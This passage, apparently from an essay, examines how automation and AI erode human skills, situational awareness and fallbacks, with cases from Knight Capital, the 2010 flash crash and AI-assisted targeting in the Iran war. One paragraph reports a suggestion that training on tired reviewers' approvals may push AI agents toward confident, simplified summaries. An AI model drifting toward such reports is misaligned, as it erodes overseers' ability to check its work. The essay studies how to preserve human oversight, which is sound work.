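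These experiments provide little evidence about decay, because a quarter of an hour is too short for people to forget how to do fractions. The people without AI had just practised on similar problems and had seen the right answer whenever they made a mistake. Most of those with AI had skipped that practice. In the repeat experiment, 61% of the people with AI said they had mainly asked it for answers, and this group later solved 65% of the test problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so the hints may not explain the difference, although the groups had done about equally well on the opening test.

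The experiments also measured willingness to try. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change how long people expect a task to take, so that working alone feels harder. Pay did not depend on correct answers, so people lost little by giving up. The researchers tested people immediately after removing the AI, so they don't know whether the effect would last even a few hours.

School learning is closer to the problem that worried Bainbridge. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse without it. The harm was smaller among students who used a version designed to tutor them.

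The Norwegian trial included seven less experienced endoscopists, who found polyps in 31.9% of examinations before they had AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards. After adjustment for differences between patients, their final rate was about the same as at the start, so they had neither learned from the AI nor lost skill. But about 17 months separated the first and last phases on average, and they might have improved over that time without AI. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. All seven had performed at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial, so the trial can't show what would happen to a doctor who trained with AI from the first day.

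### Losing track of the current situation

Even a fully skilled person cannot take over well if she doesn't know what is happening. Bainbridge called this knowledge "working storage", meaning the conclusions an operator has already drawn about what the process is doing and will do next. Operators who ran plants by hand came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build it up. Someone who takes over from a machine in an emergency has to act before she has time to do that.

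Practice does not prevent this loss, which can happen within one shift to a person whose skills are intact. It is the easiest loss to repair if the person has time to look around.

This probably contributed to the pilots' navigation errors. Without the flight computer, they had to work out for themselves where they were and what came next. "You have to build that picture, rely on it, and update it," Casner said in an article by the science news service Inside Science. About every two minutes during the flights, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Their thoughts were on something other than the flight 20% of the time when the computer was navigating and 5% of the time when they navigated themselves. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors. Casner and colleagues think these pilots may have got out of the habit of following the flight's progress,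 although a correlation among 16 people cannot establish that.

A programmer who takes over from an AI agent faces the same difficulty. Even if she is highly skilled, she has to find out which files the agent changed and why before she can safely change anything.

### Does overseeing agents wear people down?

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to people who supervise AI agents, and sum up their position as "oversight degrades the overseer." An agent produces more text and actions than anyone can follow, so its supervisor turns to shortcuts. She may assume that the agent will follow its plan, or that code is correct because it passes the tests. These shortcuts save effort, but they give her less practice in judging the work, so she comes to depend on them more.

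Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that the agents could make this worse, though they have not measured the effect. Companies often use people's approval to train and evaluate AI systems. If tired supervisors approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour confident, simplified summaries, which would make careful review even harder.

Their slogan goes further than the evidence, because the experiments on fractions and colonoscopies studied people who used AI to help with a task, not people who supervised an agent. A supervisor who reads an agent's code closely gets some practice from doing so, and may keep much of her skill. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person must authorise, and that agents are improving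 too fast for people to catch up. This reply shows why the comparison with search engines is weak, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt.

Of the remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose, regularly doing the task without AI bears most directly on skill. They also suggest moving staff between assisted and unassisted versions of the same work. Employers could send anyone who misses a planted error for a break or retraining. Other proposals, such as enforced breaks and shared shifts on long tasks, protect attention more than skill. They would also drop targets that reward volume of output. Employers could track whether people spend less and less time on each review, but Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is workplace surveillance and that managers could use the data for other purposes.

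### When a lost skill does no harm

Most engineers cannot use a slide rule, and nobody is worse off for it. Losing a skill is harmless if nobody will need it again. For that to be true, the machine must handle every case. If it stops, either a backup that won't fail for the same reason must take over, or the work must be able to wait while people relearn the skill. People must also have no other use for the skill, such as checking the machine. A pocket calculator comes close to meeting these conditions, since another one is cheap and unlikely to break on the same day. The hospital's bed software does not meet them, because ambulances keep arriving while it is down.

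The operator with 20 hard cases a year still needs her skill every few weeks. Suppose 50 hours of practice a year would bring her failure rate on those cases back down from 30% to 10%. That would prevent four failures a year, so the practice would save her time overall if each failure took up more than 12.5 hours. If the machine could also handle the 20 hard cases well, and had a reliable backup, the practice would have almost no benefit. The objection that lost skills don't matter is therefore much stronger when a machine does all of the work than when it does 98%.

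Van de Sande and colleagues make a version of this objection about colonoscopy. They describe "skill reallocation", in which doctors practise spotting growths less and focus more on other parts of the job, such as examining hidden areas of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. They think this becomes unsafe only when institutions fail to preserve the abilities that people need when the AI is absent, degraded or misleading. This is sensible, but those abilities include much of the skill that doctors were supposed to be able to give up, because they need it to recognise when the AI has missed a growth.

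Under Chin and colleagues' definition of control, a clinic can let an individual doctor's skill fade and stay in control if it has another way to get its patients examined properly. A skill can also matter because other skills build on it. Liu and colleagues give the example of fractions, which a calculator can handle but which students have to understand before they can learn algebra.

### Practice and relearning

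According to Casner and colleagues, US aviation rules in 2014 let a pilot who had not flown for almost two years fly in good visibility without passengers. The limit was six months for flying on instruments, which demands more thought. These limits match the finding that thinking skills fade sooner than hand skills.

But these rules deal with pilots who stop flying, and an airline pilot can fly every week while the automation does most of the flying. The 16 pilots in the simulator had averaged 623 hours in the air over the previous year. Many airlines also let their pilots switch off automated systems now and then for practice. Eleven of the 16 said they at least sometimes flew without the autopilot while a display still showed them which way to steer, but this practises the skills that last longest anyway. None practised navigating by radio beacon.

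Training can also fail to prepare pilots for unfamiliar faults. Seven of the pilots said that their airline's regular training at least sometimes covered puzzling instrument readings, but they handled the simulated failures no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training may cover only a few familiar faults. Bainbridge had already noted this problem with simulators, which can't reproduce faults that nobody has anticipated. She recommended teaching general strategies for unfamiliar problems and giving operators a short period of hands-on control in every shift, where the plant allowed it.

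Much less is known about how quickly people regain a skill once they need it again, and none of these studies timed it. The Norwegian trial comes closest, but it averaged each doctor's results over the whole period after the AI was removed, which could hide a poor first week. For an institution that has to take a decision back, that first week may matter most. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals schedule periods with the AI switched off and record performance with and without it separately. If hospitals also recorded daily results during those periods, they would learn how long their staff need to recover the skill.

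This practice costs money. Bainbridge called it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the greatest investment in training. The operator's employer would have to pay her to practise routine cases that the machine already handles better than she ever did.

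## Why going back becomes too expensive

Practice helps people keep a skill they already have, but their institution also needs a fallback they can use. It had one when it bought the automated system, but it can lose that fallback over the next few years through a series of decisions that each save a little money.

### How a fallback disappears

The hypothetical hospital lost the staff who assigned beds by hand without ever deciding to give up that work. Suppose its bed office had eight nurses when the software arrived. Two retired in the first year, and the hospital saw no reason to replace them. Four moved to wards that were short of staff. The last two watched a screen until a manager noticed that they had little to do and took them off the job.

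When these nurses left, the hospital lost their unwritten knowledge of the wards. It kept a binder of instructions for working without the software, and will still tell an inspector who asks that it has a manual procedure. But nobody uses the binder, so nobody has updated it since the hospital merged two wards and changed its telephone numbers.

Meanwhile, other departments connected their systems to the bed software. The cleaners' rota, the pharmacy's deliveries and the porters' job list now depend on it. The bed office used to telephone these departments when a patient moved. If the hospital switches the software off, it also has to find another way to tell the cleaners which rooms to prepare and the pharmacy where to send the drugs.

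Each of these steps was reasonable, since paying eight nurses to stand by for software that works is an obvious expense to cut. The cost of going back rose a little with each step, but it did not appear in any department's budget.

### A firm that switched off its software

Organisations are reluctant to reveal that their staff can no longer do their work, so researchers seldom see what happens after an automated system is withdrawn. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues found a case by accident while interviewing accountants about automation in general. They described it in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018) and at greater length in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023). The company, which they call AccComp to protect its identity, is a Finnish firm with almost 1,000 employees that does accounting for other businesses.

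The work concerned fixed assets, such as vehicles, machines and buildings. Suppose a client buys a van for €30,000. Its accounts may spread the cost evenly over five years, at €6,000 a year, while the tax rules let it deduct €7,500 in the first year. An accountant has to record the €1,500 difference, carry it forward and enter it on the right tax forms, and do the same for every other asset. If she stops, mismatches build up between the accounts and the tax returns, and after a few years it is hard to find where they began.

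The firm's accountants did much of this by hand until 2008, when the firm bought a specialised program. The accountants typed in what each asset had cost and how to write it off, and the program calculated the rest and filled in a copy of the tax office's form. The supplier updated the program whenever the law changed. The tax office used to query the firm's reports regularly, but now it rarely did.

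The firm did take precautions. The program could explain its figures, and the firm appointed one accountant as "key user" to attend outside training and teach the others. But the accountants rarely opened the explanations, and one remembered not paying attention during the internal training because the program would apply any new rule anyway. The firm encouraged accountants other than the key user to take outside courses but didn't require it. It never tested what they knew, although they remained legally responsible for the returns they filed.

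In 2015 senior managers replaced the asset program and the main accounting system with a single platform. They did this because they wanted uniform software, not because the asset program had failed, and they did not realise how much that program did. The new platform had no special functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to go back to spreadsheets. The key user disliked the decision and soon left the company.

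Before the change, the accountants could request features, but they did not know everything the old program did for them. One recalled that the planners left out a "luxury feature" that turned out to allocate the differences between accounts and tax. After that, nobody allocated them, because nobody knew it was necessary.

Some months later, clients and the tax agency began to ask why balance sheets did not match. One client asked how it could trust the firm's figures. When the unit's head asked an accountant where some numbers in a tax report came from, the accountant said they came from the program's report. The firm had to hire consultants from the program's supplier, who traced the missing entries and produced correct reports. According to one accountant, the firm would otherwise have faced penalties.

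The accountants then had to relearn the work. They studied tax law and the old program's manual, and asked colleagues in other departments for help. They could still open old client records in the program, so they worked out its rules by comparing its past results with their own calculations. The firm made outside courses compulsory, held workshops on example cases and had the accountants write manuals. By mid-2017, about two years after the withdrawal, their skills were clearly improving. One accountant who had handled fixed assets on the side now spent most of her time on them. The firm later tried to automate some of the repetitive steps again, but required its staff to understand them.

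Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe how the firm's dependence reinforced itself. Accountants can make tedious work easier by getting better at it, which is slow, or by giving it to a program, which helps at once. As they rely more on the program, they become less attentive and lose skill, which makes the manual work harder and the program more attractive. Managers see good results and have no reason to insist on training. The supplier also gains bargaining power, because the firm can no longer do without it.

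This evidence comes from one firm, and only four of the 16 people interviewed had lost skills themselves. They described their losses from memory, and nobody had tested them before or after. The two papers also give different figures for how long the firm had used the program, with over a decade in the first and seven years in the second. But the main events do not depend on anyone's judgement of their own skill. The firm failed to make required entries, clients complained, and outsiders had to correct the accounts.

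The firm was also lucky that it could choose the date of the withdrawal, that the supplier was still in business, and that the old records were still readable. Tax deadlines are also months apart. A hospital that lost its bed software overnight might still have its supplier, but it would have none of the other advantages.

### What remains after a system has gone

Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, argues that organisations wrongly treat withdrawing an AI system as a technical shutdown, after which things return to how they were. He calls the effects that persist "AI debris". One category, capability debris, is the expertise and judgement the organisation has lost. Data debris is the records that still contain the system's classifications, and procedural debris is the routines that still depend on its output, such as the cleaners' rota in the hospital. The other three categories cover lost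 public trust, harm that nobody has taken responsibility for repairing, and lasting harm to the people affected.

The paper is conceptual and adds little evidence that staff lose abilities, since one of its main sources for this is the 2018 study of the accounting firm. One of its two examples is a recruiting tool that Amazon developed between 2014 and 2017 and then abandoned because it marked down women's applications. Frimpong acknowledges that nobody has published evidence of how the tool affected Amazon's recruiters afterwards, so any lasting effect is an inference. His other example, a fraud-detection system used by the Dutch tax authority, has a much fuller public record, but it concerns the families wrongly accused of fraud rather than whether officials could still do the work without the system.

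The most useful part of the paper is its question for detecting capability debris: "Could staff perform the pre-AI task competently today, without the system?" A manager can ask this while the system is still running. AccComp could have asked it in any year from 2008 to 2015, when the key user still worked there. Frimpong also sets out a protocol for withdrawals, in which an organisation saves the system's records, compares its procedures with the old ones, assesses its staff and names someone responsible for what remains. But an organisation that waits until withdrawal to assess its staff may find that the people it needs have already left.

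### Easy to change early, hard to change late

AccComp could have avoided its trouble cheaply in 2008, when its accountants still knew the work, but it had no evidence then that it needed to. This is an example of the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time they know the effects, "control has become costly and slow" (Collingridge, quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

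*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee the problems of air pollution and leaded petrol. By the time these were obvious, change had become difficult because so many other things depended on the car. People also defend what they rely on. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, points out that groups with an interest in keeping a technology form as it spreads. In the hospital, these might include the pharmacy manager whose deliveries now run on time.

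The economist W. Brian Arthur explained how sensible choices can produce this kind of lock-in when a technology has increasing returns, meaning that it becomes more valuable to each user as more people adopt it. Suppose one system is worth 8 to its first user and 1 more for every earlier user, while a rival is worth 2 to its first user and 4 more for every earlier user. The first buyer chooses the system worth 8. The next compares 9 with 2, and the tenth compares 17 with 2, so everyone chooses the same system. If the first nine had chosen the rival, it would be worth 38 to the tenth. Each buyer chose the system that was worth more at the time, but the group ended up with the worse one. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) found that the usual remedies, such as modest taxes or subsidies, can also fail to correct such outcomes.

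Arthur studied competition between technologies in markets, but a similar process can occur inside an organisation, where the old method becomes less useful as each person abandons it. If one ward in the hospital goes back to reporting its free beds to the bed office by telephone, it gains nothing unless someone answers and the other wards telephone too. The whole hospital has to return to the old method together, which is harder than leaving it one ward at a time.

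Collingridge advised choosing decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can find mistakes quickly, and that finding and fixing them costs little. He recommended keeping several options open and, as Genus and Stirling explain, building systems from many small units instead of a few large ones. A bank with ten offices following this advice might automate loan decisions in nine and let experienced staff keep making them in the tenth. The bank could then compare the automated decisions with the staff's, and those staff could train people in the other offices.

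Croy objects that this flexibility costs money, and that Collingridge gives no way to decide how much to spend on it. If nobody can predict a technology's effects, there is no way to tell whether its mistakes will be serious enough to justify the expense. Croy would settle for ensuring that at least some of the alternatives under development are easy to correct.

His objection is good, but it is weaker for an organisation that automates existing work than for a government regulating cars in 1908. The organisation already has an alternative in its old method, and it knows from recent use that the method works and what it costs. It lacks a good estimate of how likely the new system is to fail badly and how much a failure would cost. With even a rough estimate, it can calculate what a fallback is worth.

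### What a fallback is worth

Option value is economists' term for the value of being able to change course after learning more. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, developed one form of it for decisions about nature. Nobody can restore a wilderness after a developer builds on it, but an owner who waits can still build later. Waiting therefore has extra value if the owner may learn in the meantime how much the wilderness is worth, even if the owner doesn't mind risk. The OECD defines this value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

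An organisation can get a similar benefit without delaying automation, by paying to keep a way back. Suppose an automated system earns 10 in its first year. In the second year it earns 10 again with probability 0.8, or loses 60 with probability 0.2. The expected total over the two years is

10 + (0.8 × 10) − (0.2 × 60) = 6.

Now suppose the organisation spends 3 in the first year on a fallback. If the second year goes badly, it stops the system and returns to the old method, which limits the result in that case to zero. The expected total becomes

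(10 − 3) + (0.8 × 10) + (0.2 × 0) = 15.

The fallback costs 3 and avoids an expected loss of 12, so it raises the total by 9. It would break even if the chance of a bad year were only 5%, because 5% of 60 is 3. The organisation therefore does not need a precise forecast to decide that the fallback is worth having.

A manager judged on the first year alone sees a profit of 7 with the fallback and 10 without it, so she drops it. Four times out of five, the second year goes well and she ends with 20 while a more careful colleague ends with 17, which seems to prove her right. If their employer promotes whoever earned more, it will usually promote the manager who took the larger risk. Managers may also feel their firm cannot afford a fallback if its competitors do without one. AccComp's accounting manager, who valued his staff's knowledge highly, said that margins in his business were so thin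 that automation was "the way to go".

The calculation assumes that the fallback works and that the organisation notices the bad year at once. If the organisation notices only after half the damage has happened, the fallback saves 30 instead of 60, and the expected total falls from 15 to 9.

### Testing the way back

An untested fallback may be worth less than it costs. Suppose the organisation spends 3 on a fallback that it never tests and that would work only one time in five. Suppose regular drills would cost another 1 and make it work four times in five.

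| | Year one | Good second year | Average result of a bad second year | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fallback | 10 | 10 | −60 | 6 |
| Fallback never tried | 7 | 10 | −48 | 5.4 |
| Fallback with drills | 6 | 10 | −12 | 11.6 |
| Fallback certain to work | 7 | 10 | 0 | 15 |

An organisation that never tests its fallback is worse off than one that has none. It pays for backup staff or written procedures and usually suffers the same loss anyway.

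AccComp's key user was in effect its entire reserve staff. That kept the knowledge in the firm for seven years at little cost, until the key user resigned over the system's withdrawal. An organisation that relies on a few specialists in a system should expect to lose some of them when it gives the system up. Two or three people with the same knowledge would have made the firm safer, particularly if some of them also did other work and had less reason to leave.

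A drill would also have been easy to run. Once a year, each accountant could have prepared one client's fixed-asset accounts by hand and checked them against the program's report, which would have supplied the correct answers and made marking quick. The exercise would have revealed in an afternoon if an accountant forgot to allocate the differences, a mistake the firm instead learned about from angry clients.

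The hospital has a harder task, because a failed drill could harm patients. Nurses could assign beds on paper for one shift while the software runs in the background and a supervisor compares the two. This would show whether the nurses know the wards and whether the telephone numbers still work. It would show less about a real breakdown, in which the pharmacy and the cleaners would also lose their information. To test the whole fallback, the hospital would have to cut those connections too, perhaps in one part of the building on a quiet night.

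Since its difficulties, AccComp has tried to spread knowledge through the whole team, so that staff turn to the team leader only as a last resort. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues report this as the managers' aim and leave the question of which measures actually preserve skills to later research. Rinta-Kahila does not think organisations should preserve every skill. In iTnews' *AI and skillsets*, he accepts that people already rely on technology and asks which skills they should keep, giving pilots as an example. The option-value calculation suggests that a fallback is worth keeping where a failure would do serious damage, staff would notice it in time, and they could realistically do the work themselves.

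Few managers will volunteer for a drill that may show their department cannot do its job. Frimpong sees the same problem with his withdrawal protocol, under which organisations must produce evidence that others could use against them. He thinks most will adopt it only if regulators or large customers demand it, and if the rules protect those who report failures honestly, as they do in aviation. The same conditions would probably make drills more common.

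### Does AI make it cheap to go back?

AI can now write software so quickly that an organisation may no longer need to worry about being stuck with the system it has. One example is Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in the programming language Zig and later wanted to move it to Rust, which prevents many of the memory errors that were causing crashes. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Sumner writes that the choice of language was until very recently "a one-way decision" for a project like his. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, and he estimated that a small team would need a full year to rewrite them, with no time for other improvements.

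Such estimates also tend to be too low. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how a rewrite planned for nine months can take more than two years, because the old program keeps gaining features that the team must then copy. But Sumner rewrote Bun from Zig into Rust in 11 days with an unreleased version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. (Anthropic owns Bun, and Sumner works there.) He first wrote a translation guide and tried it on three files. Then dozens of copies of the model translated all 1,448 files while other copies looked for mistakes. None of the code worked at first, and the models kept correcting it against Bun's existing tests.

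In a comment quoted by Willison (2026), the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto said that programming languages "used to be LOCK IN" but increasingly are not. He thought Bun could now move to almost any language in a week or two. This seems right for software like Bun, and it weakens part of the argument about lock-in, because a supplier has less power over a customer who can replace the supplier's program within weeks.

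But the speed depended on Bun's test suite, and AccComp had nothing like it. The suite contained about a million checks of what the program should do, and they worked whatever language the program was in. Sumner had also written the first version himself, so he could tell when the models were going wrong. The accountants could not even list what their old program did. Their old client records could have served as tests for a new program, and today an AI model could probably use them to rebuild the missing function in days, but someone would still have had to realise that a function was missing.

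A replacement can also have the same fault as the old system. If new bed software read the laboratory's changed code the same way, it would also put infected patients in shared bays, and it would pass any test written before the code changed.

Above all, Sumner replaced one piece of software with another. Returning work to people is a different task, and much of it has little to do with programming. The hospital would have to find eight nurses, release them from other duties and give them time to learn the wards. AI could help reconstruct old procedures from records, draft manuals or set practice cases. But the nurses would still need to practise, and the hospital would need enough of them for every shift.

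An organisation that can always switch to another system may decide that it does not need people as a fallback. In the earlier example, if a quick replacement cut the loss in a bad year from 60 to 15, the expected loss would be 3, exactly what the fallback costs. If the replacement cut the loss any further, the fallback would cost more than it saved. Going without the fallback could then be right for a firm whose work can wait while it replaces its software. Bun's users could keep running the old version during the 11 days of the rewrite, but the hospital would need to place its next patient within hours.

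## When events move too fast for anyone to step in

An organisation with skilled staff and a tested fallback still needs enough time to use them. Wiener (1960) argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that people could run out of time to interfere even while they kept every right to do so.

Wiener was answering people who assumed that a machine must stay under human control because people had built it. He accepted that people may eventually understand any machine, but argued that a fast machine can finish its task long before they do, and then their criticism "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". He gave the example of a driver whose car hits a wall before she can react to what she sees.

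Wiener compared the problem to locomotor ataxia, a nervous disorder. A patient's muscles and motor nerves may be sound, but he cannot stand up because he cannot sense what position his body is in. A working off switch is similarly useless to someone who cannot tell when to press it. Late information does not help either, because a patient who learns that he was leaning to the left a minute ago has already fallen over.

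In the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy enchants a broom to carry water and can't make it stop. Wiener remarked that the boy might have drowned if he had had to search his master's library for the right spell. Wiener also gave an example in which nothing has to move especially fast: the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production.

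### Comparing the times

Wiener's examples all depend on the same condition. People can prevent a harm only if

time to detect + time to understand + time to act < time until the harm is done,

counting from the moment the fault begins. The factory owner takes too long to detect the problem. The apprentice sees the flood at once but would take too long to find out how to stop it.

Shortening one of these times may not help if another is already too long. In the hypothetical hospital, the infection figures arrived two weeks after the software began misplacing patients, so a faster override button that saved the night coordinator a few seconds would have made little difference.

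Harm often builds up gradually, so the time people have to step in depends on how much loss the organisation can bear. If a fault costs a firm $1,000 a minute and the firm can afford to lose $60,000, its staff have an hour. If the system then works a hundred times faster and gets the same share of its decisions wrong, they have 36 seconds, even though they can't think any faster than before.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

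Knight Capital was a brokerage that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On August 1, 2012, a software fault cost it more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated, and its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) contains a detailed timeline.

In late July, a technician installed new trading code on seven of eight servers but missed the eighth, which still held an old function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003, but the new code reused the signal that switched it on. The function originally stopped sending orders once it had bought or sold all the shares a customer wanted. In 2005, Knight moved the code that counted those shares and did not retest Power Peg.

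The first warning came at about 8:01 a.m. An internal system sent staff 97 emails before the market opened at 9:30, each reporting the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

After trading opened, the faulty server processed 212 customer orders and kept sending new orders to the market for each one. In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Its eventual loss averaged about $10 million per minute of trading.

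Senior staff saw a large position building up as soon as the market opened, but the account held positions from several sources, and they could not easily tell where this one came from. Their monitoring tool lagged when trading was heavy and did not display the limits they were supposed to enforce. The system kept trading while technical staff searched for the fault. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

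Knight's staff could have stopped the losses without finding the fault, by recognising that the firm had not intended these trades and disconnecting the system. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures to guide staff in such an incident, and that they needed clear guidance on when to disconnect.

Even with good guidance, people would have reacted far more slowly than the software traded. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that would stop trading. If the unwanted positions grew at a steady rate, they passed the limit in less than a second. Knight already used automatic shutdowns for some of one trading group's strategies.

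Knight also had a much earlier warning. In October 2011 it lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in the live market. It fixed that system without broadly considering whether others could also send mistaken orders. According to the SEC (2013), Knight later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges over the 2012 incident, without admitting or denying the findings.

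### A five-second pause

Two years before Knight's loss, an automatic stop had worked well in another market. In the flash crash of May 6, 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. A fund manager's program was selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures that follow the S&P 500 share index. It sold about 35,000 of them between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., according to the official investigation quoted in *The Flash Crash*, a study of high-frequency trading. By 2:45:28, buyers were offering to take fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day.

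At that moment a rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. According to the exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), the pause gave traders a chance to enter, change or cancel orders. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that selling pressure eased, buyers came back and prices began to recover. The fund manager's program kept selling until 2:51, so the market recovered without anyone having to find it and switch it off.

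CME Group also points out that the stock market, which had no such rule, kept falling after the futures had stopped. The company has an interest in praising its own rule, and one event can't prove that the pause caused the recovery. But a committee advising the regulators also thought the pause had worked well, though it warned that five seconds might be too short after a major news event, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

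A five-second pause is too short for anyone to investigate a crash. A trader might have just enough time to notice that prices looked low or to cancel an order, though a trading program could do much more. The pause may have helped mainly by interrupting a run of automatic sales, which gave people several minutes to work out what was happening.

### When it is safe to pause

The Chicago rule is a kind of circuit breaker. In markets, the term means a rule that halts trading when some measurement crosses a preset limit, much as an electrical circuit breaker cuts the current when wiring is overloaded. A circuit breaker detects a problem and acts almost instantly, without anyone having to identify the cause first. People can then look for the cause without the harm growing in the meantime.

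People still have to make an important decision beforehand about what to measure and where to set the limit. This fits Wiener's advice that people who cannot interfere with a machine once it starts should first be sure of its purpose.

An automatic limit can prevent harm only if the quantity it measures changes before the harm is done. Knight had an automatic limit on how far an order's price could be from the market price, but it did not apply to the 212 orders. A price limit also cannot catch a system that sends too many orders at normal prices. In the hospital, a circuit breaker based on waiting times would never have tripped, because waiting times stayed short. If a limit is so strict that it halts work every week for no good reason, managers will probably loosen it or turn it off.

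A circuit breaker also works only if stopping is safe. Investors lose little when they cannot trade for five seconds, although a halt of several days could ruin someone who urgently needs to sell. An aircraft whose flight controls stop in mid-air may crash. In such cases designers have to provide a safe fallback. A self-driving car can slow down and pull over. A hospital whose bed software stops can send ambulances elsewhere while nurses assign beds by hand, if some of them still know how to do it.

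### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026. US forces used the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes how the system combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield. The system also identifies which unit is best placed to strike a target and suggests how to do it. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) says it helped US and Israeli forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

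One person working for 24 hours without a break would have about 86 seconds to review each of 1,000 targets. Several people could divide the targets and spend longer on each.

| Reviewers on duty at any time | Time available per target |
|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds |
| 10 | 14 minutes |
| 50 | 72 minutes |
| 100 | 2 hours 24 minutes |

Reviewers can also start checking targets before the day of the strikes. US officials had been developing possible targets in Iran for several years, and they reportedly added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the war, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. The figure of 86 seconds is therefore a reference point, not an estimate of how long anyone spent. Still, Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that the time operators have to review targets is "exceedingly small".

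The pace is also partly a choice. If a careful review takes two hours and 50 reviewers are on duty at all times, they can review 600 targets in a day. A commander who wants to strike 1,000 in one day has to find more reviewers, start the reviews earlier or accept quicker ones.

Extra reviewers help because each target can be checked separately. They would have helped Knight less, because its staff had one fault to find. They also add little protection when they all consult the same outdated record, even if none of them approves targets out of habit.

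### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. O'Connor reports that 156 civilians died, including 120 children. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, and attributed the attack to two US cruise missiles. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. US officials have confirmed American involvement to reporters, but as of September the military had not officially acknowledged responsibility, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026).

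Press accounts differ over how much Maven contributed. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* calls the early rush to blame AI mistaken. The Decoder, summarising a Los Angeles Times report, writes that an intelligence analyst had flagged changes at the site in 2019. Nobody saw the note, and the systems involved did not share information.

Bloomberg's investigation, which EconoTimes summarises, describes a larger role for Maven. People involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that military records still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and that Maven recommended it for attack. They said some staff at US Central Command, which ran the operation, trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Maven had cut the time spent on target lists from hours to minutes. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site,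 an omission Bloomberg linked to staff cuts.

Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) likewise attributes the strike partly to old satellite images and reliance on AI-assisted targeting. Maven ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Stan's *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role Claude had played. He added that the use did not violate Anthropic's policies because a human makes the final decision.

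People may have failed to correct a record, and Maven may then have passed the error on to other people who accepted it. The Pentagon's findings might show which failure mattered most, but O'Connor wrote on November 26 that it had still not released them. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) points to mistaken US strikes in Afghanistan in 2015 and 2021.

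The military had about ten years to discover its mistake, so lack of time on the day cannot be the whole explanation. Satellite images showed separate entrances by early 2016 and an outdoor play area by 2017, according to a Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A hurried review would still matter because it was the last chance to catch the error, and someone who looked at a recent image might have noticed the play area within minutes.

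Waiting would also have been fairly safe. A building does not move, so planners could have left sites with old intelligence off the first day's list and rechecked them. If the site had been a real base, they would have lost some of the advantage of surprise. The crew of the USS Vincennes had a harder choice in 1988, when they shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. They were within range of enemy aircraft, so they could have been killed if they had waited and the plane had been hostile.

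Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI copying existing military tasks can speed up this kind of error. The Yeshiva World reports that Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. Software could probably compare thousands of old records with recent images faster than any team of analysts, but it would have missed the analyst's 2019 note unless someone had connected it to the system that held the note.

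## Why a human with the final say often cannot use it

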